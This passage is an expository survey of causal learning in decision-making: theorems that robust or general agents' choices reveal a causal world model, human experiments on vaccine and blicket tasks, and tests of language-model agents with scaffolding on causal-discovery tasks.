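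### Why average payoffs don't separate probabilities from utilities

If both the mechanism and the utilities are unknown, average payoffs can't fill in either. Suppose three drugs either cure a patient or do nothing, and their average payoffs are 30, 40 and 45. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Value of a cure | Drug 1 cures | Drug 2 cures | Drug 3 cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 100 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
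| Second explanation | 50 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

More trials would only make the three averages more precise. Now the learner gets a new option of giving two courses of drug 1, each with an independent chance of working. Under the first explanation, this cures 1 − 0.7² = 51% of patients and is worth 51, so it is better than drug 3. Under the second, it cures 84% and is worth 42, so drug 3 is better. A learner who had kept the individual payoffs would know which explanation is right, because a successful treatment has a payoff of 100 under the first and 50 under the second.

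The vaccine problem has the same ambiguity. Averages of 131.25 for L and 75 for W would fit the chain model if each gene is worth 100. They would also fit the common-cause model if gene B is worth 100 and gene A is worth about 102. The new substance activates gene A, so it would be worth 175 under the chain model and about 102 under the common-cause model.

Choices can be just as ambiguous. One farmer thinks wet and dry seasons are equally likely but values a tonne of grain three times as much in a dry season. Her neighbour values grain the same in both but thinks a dry season is three times as likely as a wet one. Both give the same relative weight to grain in dry seasons, so they rank every crop the same way. Savage's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world, which rules out the first farmer's values.

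Average payoffs reveal the probabilities if the utilities are known and differ enough. Three utilities are enough for the four possible results of applying L. Suppose one utility is 1 when gene A is active, another is 1 when B is active, and a third is 1 when both are, and each is 0 otherwise. The three average payoffs are then the probabilities of those events, and the probabilities of all four results follow by subtraction. With m outcomes, m − 1 suitably chosen utilities are enough. The proofs that competence across many goals requires a model of the mechanism use a similar idea.

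## Proofs that competence across many goals requires a model of the mechanism

The doctor worked out how much her patient valued surviving with side effects by changing the odds of a gamble until the patient was indifferent. The same method can uncover probabilities. If we know what an agent wants, we can vary a probability we control until the agent switches its choice, then calculate the unknown probability that makes both choices equally good.

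*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this method to prove that if an agent does well under a wide enough range of interventions, its choices reveal a causal model of its environment. Later work proves similar results for agents that pursue many goals in one environment.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

Suppose an agent has to guess whether gene B is active in bacteria treated with L. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can't see the genes, and its guess doesn't affect them. We tell it how someone has interfered with the bacteria and watch only what it guesses. If the chain model is true and the agent always makes the best guess, we can find out how gene A affects gene B:

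1. We tell the agent that someone has activated gene A. It guesses that B is active, because the probability is 0.75.
2. We describe a lottery instead. With probability q, someone activated A, and otherwise someone switched B off. B is now active with probability 0.75q.
3. We lower q from 1 until the guess changes. This happens at q = 2/3, where B is equally likely to be active or inactive.
4. We divide ½ by ⅔ and get 0.75, the probability that B is active when someone activates A.

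We then repeat this with gene A switched off, using a lottery in which someone may switch B on. The answer is now zero, so A must affect B. Under the common-cause model, we would get 0.65 whether A was on or off, so we would draw no arrow from A to B.

For a larger model, Richens and Everitt fix every variable except one and recover that variable's probabilities. Any other variable whose value changes those probabilities is a parent. They start with the direct causes of the utility and work backwards. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep control of the utility when things change, the agent has to know how the utility's direct causes work, then how their causes work, and so on.

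The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Guessing meets this condition, but applying L to the bacteria would not.
- No single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent may not observe them. The observer knows the list of variables and the utility function.
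- The agent does well under every local intervention and every lottery over them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for instance by fixing its value or flipping it.

If the agent's choices are optimal, they determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. This fails only in finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much another one varies but never changes the average utility of any decision.

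Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also cover agents whose regret is at most δ. For small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Suppose the guessing agent may lose up to 0.03 per guess on average. It can then switch anywhere between q = 0.647 and q = 0.687, so our estimate of the true 0.75 lies between 0.73 and 0.77. If it may lose up to 0.06, the estimate lies between about 0.71 and 0.80. The recovered graph can miss arrows whose effects are smaller than these errors, but it contains no false arrows.

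Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden two-valued variables. For different limits on regret, they compared the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities with those from random guessing. The simulation checks that the procedure works, but it doesn't test how the procedure would do on a large system, because two variables allow only three graphs.

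They also prove the converse. An agent whose causal model has small errors can compute a policy whose regret is proportional to those errors, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) studies planning with a causal model when the agent doesn't know what has changed. Its example is a delivery rover that moves from a mild city to a place with different friction and visibility. The rover assigns a probability to each possible change, updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem as it travels, and uses them to plan. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on.

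### Agents that can relearn

The theorem implies that limits on identifying causes from data also limit what an agent can learn to do from that data. Suppose an agent learns to diagnose a disease from unlimited records of who had the disease and who had a certain symptom. The agent can't tell from these records which causes the other. A drug that suppresses the symptom would make the disease rarer if the symptom causes the disease, but would otherwise leave it as common as before. So no training method that uses only these records can guarantee good diagnoses after every such change.

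In the guessing example, we tell the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this doesn't weaken their result, because an agent that can cope without being told could ignore the information. Their argument is right for an agent that relies on what it already knows, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment and who can't experiment on them.

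It is less clear what the theorem implies about an agent that collects new data after each change. A payoff learner who restarts a bandit algorithm every time will eventually choose well in each environment. Her choices in all these environments together determine the causal model, but she learned to make them from the new data, without having that model beforehand.

A correct causal model doesn't always make relearning faster, either. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the correct model adapts fastest after an intervention. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) tested this for one cause and one effect by comparing the correct model with one whose arrow points the wrong way. The correct model had a clear theoretical advantage after interventions on the cause, but the wrong model sometimes adapted faster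 after interventions on the effect. In the simulations where this happened, the correct model was still faster on average over both kinds of intervention.

### Decisions that change the environment

Most decisions do affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the theorem to such cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also give conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to recover the full model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

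An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, states what the observer must know before applying the method: which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and all the probabilities involved. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler and knows what month it is. The month affects the chance of rain, rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the agent is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using water. Here the observer must already know the whole graph and how the grass gets wet, so only the probabilities of the months and of rain in each month are left to recover.

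In the vaccine problem, L acts directly on gene A and W on gene B, so the observer would have to know in advance how both genes work, and nothing would be left to recover. This version also requires the agent's choices to be exactly optimal. The extension is real but, at least in this form, narrower than its title suggests.

### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent observes the full state of a finite system and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance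 of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

For example, such goals can reveal the unknown probability P that pressing a button lights a lamp. The agent must step left or right, then press the button 50 times. After stepping left, it succeeds if the lamp lights at most k times, and after stepping right, it succeeds if the lamp lights more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is small and switches to left when k reaches about 50P, so if it switches at k = 25, P must be close to one half.

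Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, this is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. Other values give:

| True probability P | Steps n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
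| 0.5 | 201 | 0.2 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.2 | 0.022 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 401 steps still reveals a fairly accurate model. But that model can miss rare events. In the last row, the possible error is more than twice the true probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened.

The bound is also conservative. In the lamp example, if an agent with a failure rate of 20% switches at k = 25, P must be between about 0.48 and 0.52. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' result that, for competent agents and long goals, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

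They tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random system with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover the model, at least in a small system.

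### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The other theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach with their next action. Such an agent's policy need not limit what the transition probabilities could be. Suppose a red button lights the lamp with probability P and a blue button never does. An agent that presses red when it wants light and blue when it wants darkness is optimal whether P is 0.01 or 0.99.

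The guessing agent also makes one immediate choice at a time, but we could recover probabilities from it because the lottery gave us a known probability to compare with the unknown one. Savage's theory uses a spin of a fair wheel for the same purpose. We have no lottery with the lamp, but counting how many times it lights in 50 presses gives us a scale.

The two approaches also recover different things. Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each result of each action, which may not determine the causal graph. If genes A and B change in the same step, an agent can pursue any goal with L and W without knowing whether A affects B or an unseen property of the cell links them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

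### What an agent has to remember

In all these theorems, the agent knows which goal or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows its environment, so the agent has to infer it from experience. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, the wrong action reduces total reward by at least 1 unit, and future rewards are not discounted. If the agent's expected loss is at most 0.1 in each environment, the total variation distance between its two distributions of memory states must be at least 0.8.

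One example is a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target is up or down, but the up and down controls are swapped in one of the two environments. An agent that picks a direction at random and sticks to it succeeds half the time.

| Agent | Success rate | Error in predicting the next position at the fork | Error without using the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
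| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The agent without memory did worse than chance because it often hesitated at the fork or turned back. On the first visit to the fork, no agent's internal state indicated whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had entered one arm and come back, a simple classifier could predict this from the agent's internal state with at least 97% accuracy.

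The experiment doesn't quite test the theorem, which compares the agent with one that is optimal for its environment and so turns the right way immediately. No agent can match that on its first visit to the fork, because the corridor gives no clue about the controls. The results do show that agents form useful memories once they have evidence to remember. They also show that success doesn't always come with a recoverable model, since the most successful agent with memory had the less accurate predictions.

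Yamin and colleagues also prove that one can reconstruct the transition probabilities from memory, but the proof needs the further assumption that the memory is enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of test goals that depend on the next state. If the set is rich enough, a memory that meets this assumption is almost a model by definition.

### What "contains a model" means

Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy determines a model of its environment. They infer that the agent must have learned this model, but the theorem doesn't establish that. An engineer who knows the environment could, in principle, calculate the best action for every goal and every possible history, and store the answers in a table. An agent that looks up its actions in this table would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the transition probabilities from its choices,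 even though it has learned nothing from experience and does no planning.

The theorem still limits where such a policy can come from. The engineer had to know the probabilities, and a training process would have to get them from data. If the data don't determine the probabilities, training can't reliably produce an agent that handles all these goals. This reading is well supported, and it is enough to rule out a general agent that avoids the difficulty of learning how its environment works.

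The agent may still be unable to use the model. We could recover the probabilities from the table and plan for a completely new kind of goal, but the agent's table would have no entry for that goal. Richens and colleagues write that they prove a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Even so, the result is stronger than some earlier ones. People often take the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that any deterministic policy counts as a model under that theorem, even one that takes the same action in every state. They also note that a theorem like Savage's may assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, so the assignment is not evidence of what the agent has learned. Their own theorem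 recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

An observer can't easily check that assumption, because measuring an agent's failure rate requires knowing the best possible chance of success, which depends on the probabilities she wants to recover. If she assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, which may be wrong.

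### How wide the range has to be

The causal theorem requires the agent to choose well under a very wide range of interventions, including interventions on variables it never observes. If ten two-valued variables affect the utility and the graph is unknown, there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 ways to fix all but one of them. The proof finds a switching point for each, and the agent has to choose well in all these cases. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the model, but they don't prove how much.

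The theorem about goals needs less variety. To estimate one transition probability, the proof uses only n either-or goals. But these goals are unusual because they depend on how often something happens in a long series of attempts. A robot might be excellent at repairs and deliveries but hopeless at judging whether a lamp will light more than 25 times in 50. The goals also have to span many steps. With a failure rate of 20% and P = 0.5, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only for goals of more than 6,000 steps.

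Neither theorem conflicts with earlier results about a single goal. A learner who turns on the master switch in every round has no regret, even though she never finds out which switch powers the machine. Her choice shows only that no other option does better on average. In the vaccine problem, too, picking L over W is right under both models, so a learner's choice doesn't reveal which model she favours until the new substance arrives.

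A decision maker who will only ever have one goal and a fixed set of options may be better off without the model, since preparing for every goal can take many times more data than preparing for one. She could also handle a short list of goals by remembering the best option for each. As goals or interventions are added to the list, her choices reveal more about the mechanism, and it becomes harder to choose well without knowing it.

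## Experiments with people

A learner with one goal doesn't need a model of the mechanism, but she may learn one anyway while pursuing that goal. Meder and Hagmayer designed the vaccine problem to test whether people learn such a model.

### The vaccine experiments

Sixty undergraduates at the University of Göttingen took part in the first study, twenty in each of three conditions. One group faced the chain model and another the common-cause model. The third group faced a common-cause model with causal strengths of 0.75, as in the chain, instead of 0.65, which raises the average payoff of L to 150. The students had to produce as much vaccine as they could. The experimenters told them that the genes might affect each other, but not how the substances worked or that the options would change.

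Participants made 100 choices between L, W and doing nothing. After each choice they saw which genes became active and how much vaccine this produced. Then the new substance arrived, and they made ten more choices without feedback. Afterwards they estimated the payoff of each option and said which of two printed graphs, a chain and a common cause, they thought was correct.

| | Chain | Common cause (0.65) | Common cause (0.75) |
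|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of L in the first 100 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| Choices of the new substance in the last 10 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Average estimate of L's payoff | 135 | 141 | 157 |
| Average estimate of the new substance's payoff | 140 | 112 | 114 |
| True payoff of the new substance | 175 | 100 | 100 |
| Students who picked the correct graph | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The third condition is the best comparison with the chain. In both conditions, gene B was active in 75% of the trials in which gene A was active. A student who mistook this association for an effect of A on B would have expected the new substance to yield 175, and would have switched to it in either condition. Students in the third condition mostly stayed with L, so most of them did not make that mistake.

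The students may have avoided it by using timing, though. In the chain condition, gene A came on one second before gene B, while in the common-cause conditions both came on at once. Real mechanisms often have delays like this, and using them is sensible. But the delay makes it hard to say how much the students learned from the frequencies of the results.

The frequencies alone were enough to show which causal model was correct. In the first common-cause condition, a student who used L 78 times would have seen gene B active without gene A about 18 times, which never happens in the chain model. Six of the twenty students still picked the chain, so more trials would probably not have helped them much.

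Students in the chain condition valued the new substance at only 5 units more than L on average, yet they chose it nearly 80% of the time. An average of 140 could mean that slightly more than half of them expected 175 and the rest 100, or that all of them were unsure which model was true. Each student's choices, estimates and graphs mostly agreed with one another (kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

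Each condition had twenty students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap of 3.6 choices between the chain and the first common-cause condition has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.7. If all twenty students in a condition guessed, fourteen or more would pick the correct graph about 6% of the time.

The students also never had to give up payoff in order to learn, because L was both the best of the original options and the only informative one. They still used W or did nothing in about a quarter of the trials, and as a result those in the chain condition earned about 13% less than they could have. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a mechanism when the best option happens to reveal it, but it didn't test whether they would give up payoff to learn it.

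### Removing a gene

The second study, with 48 students, changed the mechanism instead of the options. A third gene, C, was worth 50, and W activated it with probability 0.8. L was worth 140 on average under both a chain and a common-cause model. After 100 choices with feedback, the students learned that the next bacteria had no gene A. In the chain model, this made L worthless, so W was the better choice, worth 40 on average. In the common-cause model, L could still activate gene B and was worth 70, so it remained better than W.

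Students in the chain condition chose W in 7.2 of the ten test trials on average. Those in the common-cause condition only slightly preferred L, the better option, choosing it in 5.5 trials. Meder and Hagmayer suspect that some of them liked W because it paid out more often (in 80% of trials, against 70% for L), although it paid half as much. These students' estimates were more accurate than their choices, averaging 67 for L. In the chain condition, the average estimate for L was 38, when it should have been zero.

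This time the students had to draw the causal graph themselves, and they did much worse than when they chose between two graphs. Only a third drew the right graph. Another 27% drew one in which L affects both genes directly and A also affects B. The remaining 40% drew graphs that contradicted what they had seen.

The students who drew an extra arrow could still choose well. In the chain condition, L failed to activate gene A in about 15 of a typical student's trials, and gene B never came on in those trials. A student who noticed this could conclude that any direct arrow from L to B had no strength. As in Spiegler's analysis, extra arrows do little harm to a person who estimates their strength correctly.

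### What people believe beforehand

The students in these two studies started without a causal hypothesis. People who already have one can draw a different lesson from the same experience. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which Meder and Hagmayer summarise, participants saw identical results but had been led to expect different causal structures. They came to very different conclusions and reacted differently when the system changed.

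Hagmayer and Meder, in *Repeated causal decision making*, found that people use the consequences of their decisions to revise their existing causal beliefs and form new ones. Their experiments again showed close agreement among people's causal hypotheses, expected payoffs and choices.

People may be less careful when someone else supplies the hypothesis. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* reports economic experiments in which people saw correlational data and conflicting explanations of it, much like the records that the two Alzheimer's doctors interpreted in opposite ways. Most people behaved in one of three ways: they followed whichever explanation promised the most, chose cautiously, or checked how well each explanation fitted the data. Only the last group used the data to judge the mechanism, and some explanations were built in ways that hid a bad fit from them. More people preferred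 the more complex explanation than preferred the simpler one.

### Betting on a hidden cause

Cheryl's problem, in which a hidden variable affects both what she does and what happens to her, is harder than any problem in the vaccine studies. Ortega, Lee and Stocker (2015), in *Causal reasoning in a prediction task with hidden causes*, turned such a problem into a betting game. One box contains four white balls, and the other contains one white and three red. The all-white box starts on the left, and in a quarter of rounds the computer swaps the boxes. Then either the computer or the player picks a box, and the player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from it. When the computer picks, it always takes the box with the red balls.

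In the main game the player can't see into the boxes. If the computer picks the left box, it must have swapped them, so the chance of a white ball is 25%. If the player picks the left box herself, her choice says nothing about a swap, and the chance is

¾ × 1 + ¼ × ¼ ≈ 81%

The two cases differed on the screen only in who made the choice. Under the betting rule, a player lost least on average if her bets matched her true beliefs.

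Five students at the University of Pennsylvania played at least 600 rounds each. They first trained with transparent boxes, where it makes no difference who picks, since the player can see the balls. From the start of the main game, four of the five bet differently on their own picks than on the computer's, and their bets hardly changed between its first and last hundred rounds. These four therefore seem to have worked out the difference from what they knew about the boxes, without learning each probability anew.

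The fifth student did not clearly distinguish the two cases. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate between 28% and 99%, and Ortega and colleagues did not aim to measure differences between people. Their result is good evidence that some people can do this after training, but it is almost no evidence of how many can.

### When a target gets in the way

People's goals also affect what they learn. In the mid-1990s, Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak gave people a simulated biology laboratory in which they could change several inputs and watch how the outputs responded. People who had a specific target for the outputs reached it. But when they later had to reach a different target, they did worse than people whom the researchers had encouraged to explore the system freely and systematically.

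For example, suppose that in a tank, each dose of salt adds three prawns and each dose of oxygen adds one. Someone who needs 40 more prawns adds ten doses of each and gets exactly 40. She would have got the same result if each dose of either added two prawns, or if salt added one and oxygen three, so she can't tell which is true. An explorer who changes one input at a time learns how many prawns a dose of each adds. If the salt then runs out, the explorer knows that 40 more prawns will take 40 doses of oxygen, while the first person might well guess 20.

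The conflict here has a different source from the one in the panel of eight switches. There, even an ideal learner had to lose payoff to find the right switch. The person at the tank could have changed one input at a time on her way to the target with little loss, so she needed a better method more than extra trials.

*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, compares several explanations. In John Sweller's theory of cognitive load, constantly comparing the present state with the target uses up attention that could go into learning. Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak instead argue that a target draws people towards searching for the right settings rather than the right rules. In a third theory, specific goals can also help if they suit what there is to learn, and the review cites experiments in which they did help.

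The advantage of free exploration also depends on how hard the task is. In *When the goal gets in the way*, Pretz and Zimmerman ran three experiments in which people used the weights on a balance scale and their distances from the centre to predict which way it would tip. Exploring without a specific goal led some people to discover the rule. Among those who never discovered it, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems than those without one. Someone who explores freely and fails to find the mechanism may therefore do worse at her task than if she had pursued a specific goal.

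### Choosing what to test

An explorer has to decide which intervention to try. The most informative one is easy to calculate in small problems. If P(g) is the learner's probability for causal graph g, her uncertainty is

H = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g), summed over all graphs

and the information gain of an intervention is the average amount by which it will reduce H. The unit is the bit, about 0.69 nats. Finding out which of two equally likely graphs is true gives one bit.

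Take three lights, A, B and C. The graph is either a chain, A → B → C, or a common cause, B ← A → C, and the two are equally likely. If every link always works and no light comes on by itself, then:

| Light she turns on | If the chain is true | If the common cause is true | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C come on | B and C come on | 0 bits |
| B | C comes on | nothing else comes on | 1 bit |
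| C | nothing else comes on | nothing else comes on | 0 bits |

She should turn on B. Many people want to turn on A because it makes the most happen. If each link works only 75% of the time, A is no longer useless, but it provides only about 0.14 bits per trial, compared with 0.55 for B. The vaccine problem has the same structure: L corresponds to A, and the new substance corresponds to B.

Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015), in *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, compared information gain with a positive testing strategy. A person using positive testing takes one hypothesis at a time and looks for an intervention that would confirm it, which tends to mean turning on a light with many expected effects. Neither strategy alone described people's choices well, and a mixture of the two described individuals best.

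People began to choose more discriminating tests when they found that confirming their hypotheses made them do worse, and chose less discriminating ones under time pressure. Since people can do better when they have time and a reason to, they seem to fall short of the best choice partly because comparing several graphs at once takes effort.

In 2003, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that people prefer to intervene at the source of a causal system. Children also showed this preference in a 2016 experiment by Teresa McCormack and colleagues, in which they had to work out how three rotating shapes were connected and could intervene at least 12 times. Many of them turned the first shape, which made all three rotate whatever the connections were. Five- and six-year-olds' interventions were less informative than random ones, while seven- and eight-year-olds' were more informative, for both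 chains and common causes.

Turning on the source isn't a mistake if each active light pays something. In the vaccine studies, L was attractive both as a positive test and as a source of payoff, so we can't tell which motive led students to prefer it. Experiments on how people choose interventions often remove the payoff motive. In the task that Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink describe in *Mechanisms of active causal learning*, for example, people earned money for finding the structure of a probabilistic system, regardless of which components they activated along the way. Such tasks show how people investigate when only learning is rewarded, but people may investigate much less when they have to live with the results of their experiments.

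### Larger systems and slower feedback

With more than a few variables, there are too many possible graphs for a person to do the ideal calculation. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* studied people who intervened on variables that changed continuously over time, and found that most judged one pair of variables at a time instead of comparing whole graphs. The paper connects this with earlier evidence that people tend to hold a single hypothesis and make small changes to it.

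Judging variables in pairs saves work, since five variables have only 20 possible arrows, but it also leads people to mistake indirect effects for direct ones. If substance L affects gene B only through gene A, someone who looks only at L and B will see a strong effect and may draw an arrow between them. This mistake is harmless as long as gene A is present and working. If gene A is missing, she will keep using L even though it no longer has any effect.

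The mechanism was unusually easy to see in the vaccine studies because students observed every gene after every choice. Meder and Hagmayer expect people to depend more on what they already know as the number of variables grows. That seems right, but an experiment with two or three unfamiliar genes can't measure how well prior knowledge makes up for missing data.

Laboratory experiments also differ from ordinary decisions in their timing. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, points out that trials in most research on causal learning are seconds apart, whereas in everyday life people often get their data over days and weeks. The Göttingen students could compare one batch of bacteria with the last while they still remembered it clearly, but someone trying a new medicine has to remember how she felt days earlier and what else she had taken.

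## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can learn a mechanism by acting on it. The agents are mostly language models, which choose an action, receive a description of the result and choose again. Some tests score what the agent reports about the mechanism, while others score only how well it reaches a goal. Results go out of date quickly, because a task that every model fails one year may be easy for the next year's models.

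### The blicket machine

Gopnik and Sobel introduced the blicket detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. The machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The learner puts objects on the machine to find out which ones are blickets and which of two rules applies. Under the "any" (disjunctive) rule, one blicket is enough to switch the machine on, while the "all" (conjunctive) rule requires every blicket to be on it.

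Four objects have 16 possible sets of blickets, and with two possible rules that makes 32 hypotheses. Suppose A and B are the blickets, and the learner tries each object alone. Under the "any" rule, A and B each switch the machine on and C and D do not, which leaves only the correct hypothesis. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off in all four tests, and 12 hypotheses remain.

She could instead test three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. Under the "all" rule, the machine then fails only when A or B is missing, and four tests again leave only the correct hypothesis. Under the "any" rule, the machine works every time, and 12 hypotheses remain. Which rule is harder therefore depends on the tests a learner chooses. Most people start with single objects, which makes the "all" rule harder for them.

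Early language models did badly at this task. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA, a Google model, mostly could not keep track of the evidence. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models favour the "any" rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in the 2025 study reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Adults have a similar bias, and young children seem to have less of it.

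### Adults and six models on the same task

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 adults and six language models on a version of this task in which two of the four objects were blickets. One group of 102 adults, the explorers, chose their own tests and stopped when they wanted to. Each person in a second group watched one explorer's tests. People in a third group proposed tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own. Half of each group faced one rule and half faced the other. Each model chose its own tests in 24 trials per rule, four for each possible pair of blickets.

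| Found both the blickets and the rule | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
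| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every model did worse on the "all" rule, but for GPT-5 the difference was only two trials. GPT-5 also did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

The top performers were more efficient, though, averaging 8.5 tests under the "all" rule, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5 in its successful trials and 11.2 for all the adults who succeeded. Adults overall averaged 9.6 tests, so those who failed must have averaged about six.

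Adults did better when they chose their own tests. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. The watchers saw the same evidence, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have done equally well in both groups. Samiei and colleagues suggest that explorers benefit because they can test whichever hypothesis they have in mind. Only 12% of the people who proposed tests but saw someone else's results identified the right objects, perhaps because those results often didn't match the tests they had proposed. The models chose their own tests in every trial, so the study didn't measure whether this helps them too.

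This task measures only knowledge of the mechanism, because tests carry no penalty and it doesn't matter whether the machine is on or off. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a similar task to measure how models investigate. For 45 turns, the model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a set of objects. The researchers compare how many tests fit its current guess with how many don't, which should reveal the positive testing that Coenen and colleagues found in people.

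### What scaffolding changes

By 2026 the standard task was too easy for some models. Alderete and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it every time without help. They had told the model both possible rules beforehand, whereas the adults in the other study learned what the two rules were only after they had finished testing.

They therefore made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. There are five objects, and at first A and B are both needed to turn on the machine. After the machine has come on three times, the rule changes without warning, and now C, D and E are all needed. The model can take up to 75 actions and can answer at any point.

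The researchers compared the plain model with two scaffolded versions, in which other software guides the model's work. One version gives the model a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. The other adds monitors to this plan. A smaller model regularly checks for signs such as a rule that worked and then stopped working. If it finds one, the software tells the main model to investigate. Each version played 50 episodes:

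| Outcome | Plain model | With plan | With plan and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (counted as correct) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered just after the change, without testing again (wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Kept testing and found the new rule | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Kept testing but gave a wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total correct | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The plan helped the model search through combinations. When the plain model noticed the change but got the new rule wrong, it always answered that all five objects were blickets. The plan also led the model to switch the machine on more often, so it triggered the change more often and then answered before noticing it. The monitors mostly prevented these premature answers.

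The monitors, like the fallback beliefs of Halpern and colleagues, do part of the learner's work, since the researchers wrote one of them specifically to look for a change of rule. The plain model can often revise its hypothesis without a monitor, since it found the new rule in 22 of the 30 episodes in which it kept testing.

Scaffolding didn't help with every kind of difficulty. In another version, the right pair of objects switched the machine on only 70% of the time. All three agents got 73% to 77% of episodes right, even though a monitor for unreliable results was usually triggered. Repeating tests would help a lot, because the right pair would fail three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But the scaffolding had no method for weighing repeated results. In a version where the order of the objects mattered, the plain model succeeded in 20% of episodes and the fully scaffolded one in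 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### CausaLab

The blicket task doesn't require the learner to estimate numbers or work out how one cause affects another. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both in a simulated laboratory. The variables are a crystal's resonance frequency and properties such as its temperature. The software randomly draws a new causal graph and new equations for each episode, so the agent can't rely on memorised causal facts.

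An episode of the main test works like this:

1. The agent sees two records of earlier measurements.
2. It changes one property at a time on a test crystal and sees how the others respond. With k variables it can do this up to 4(k − 1) times, or 20 times for six variables.
3. It predicts the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same causal model. It can see all the other properties of this crystal.
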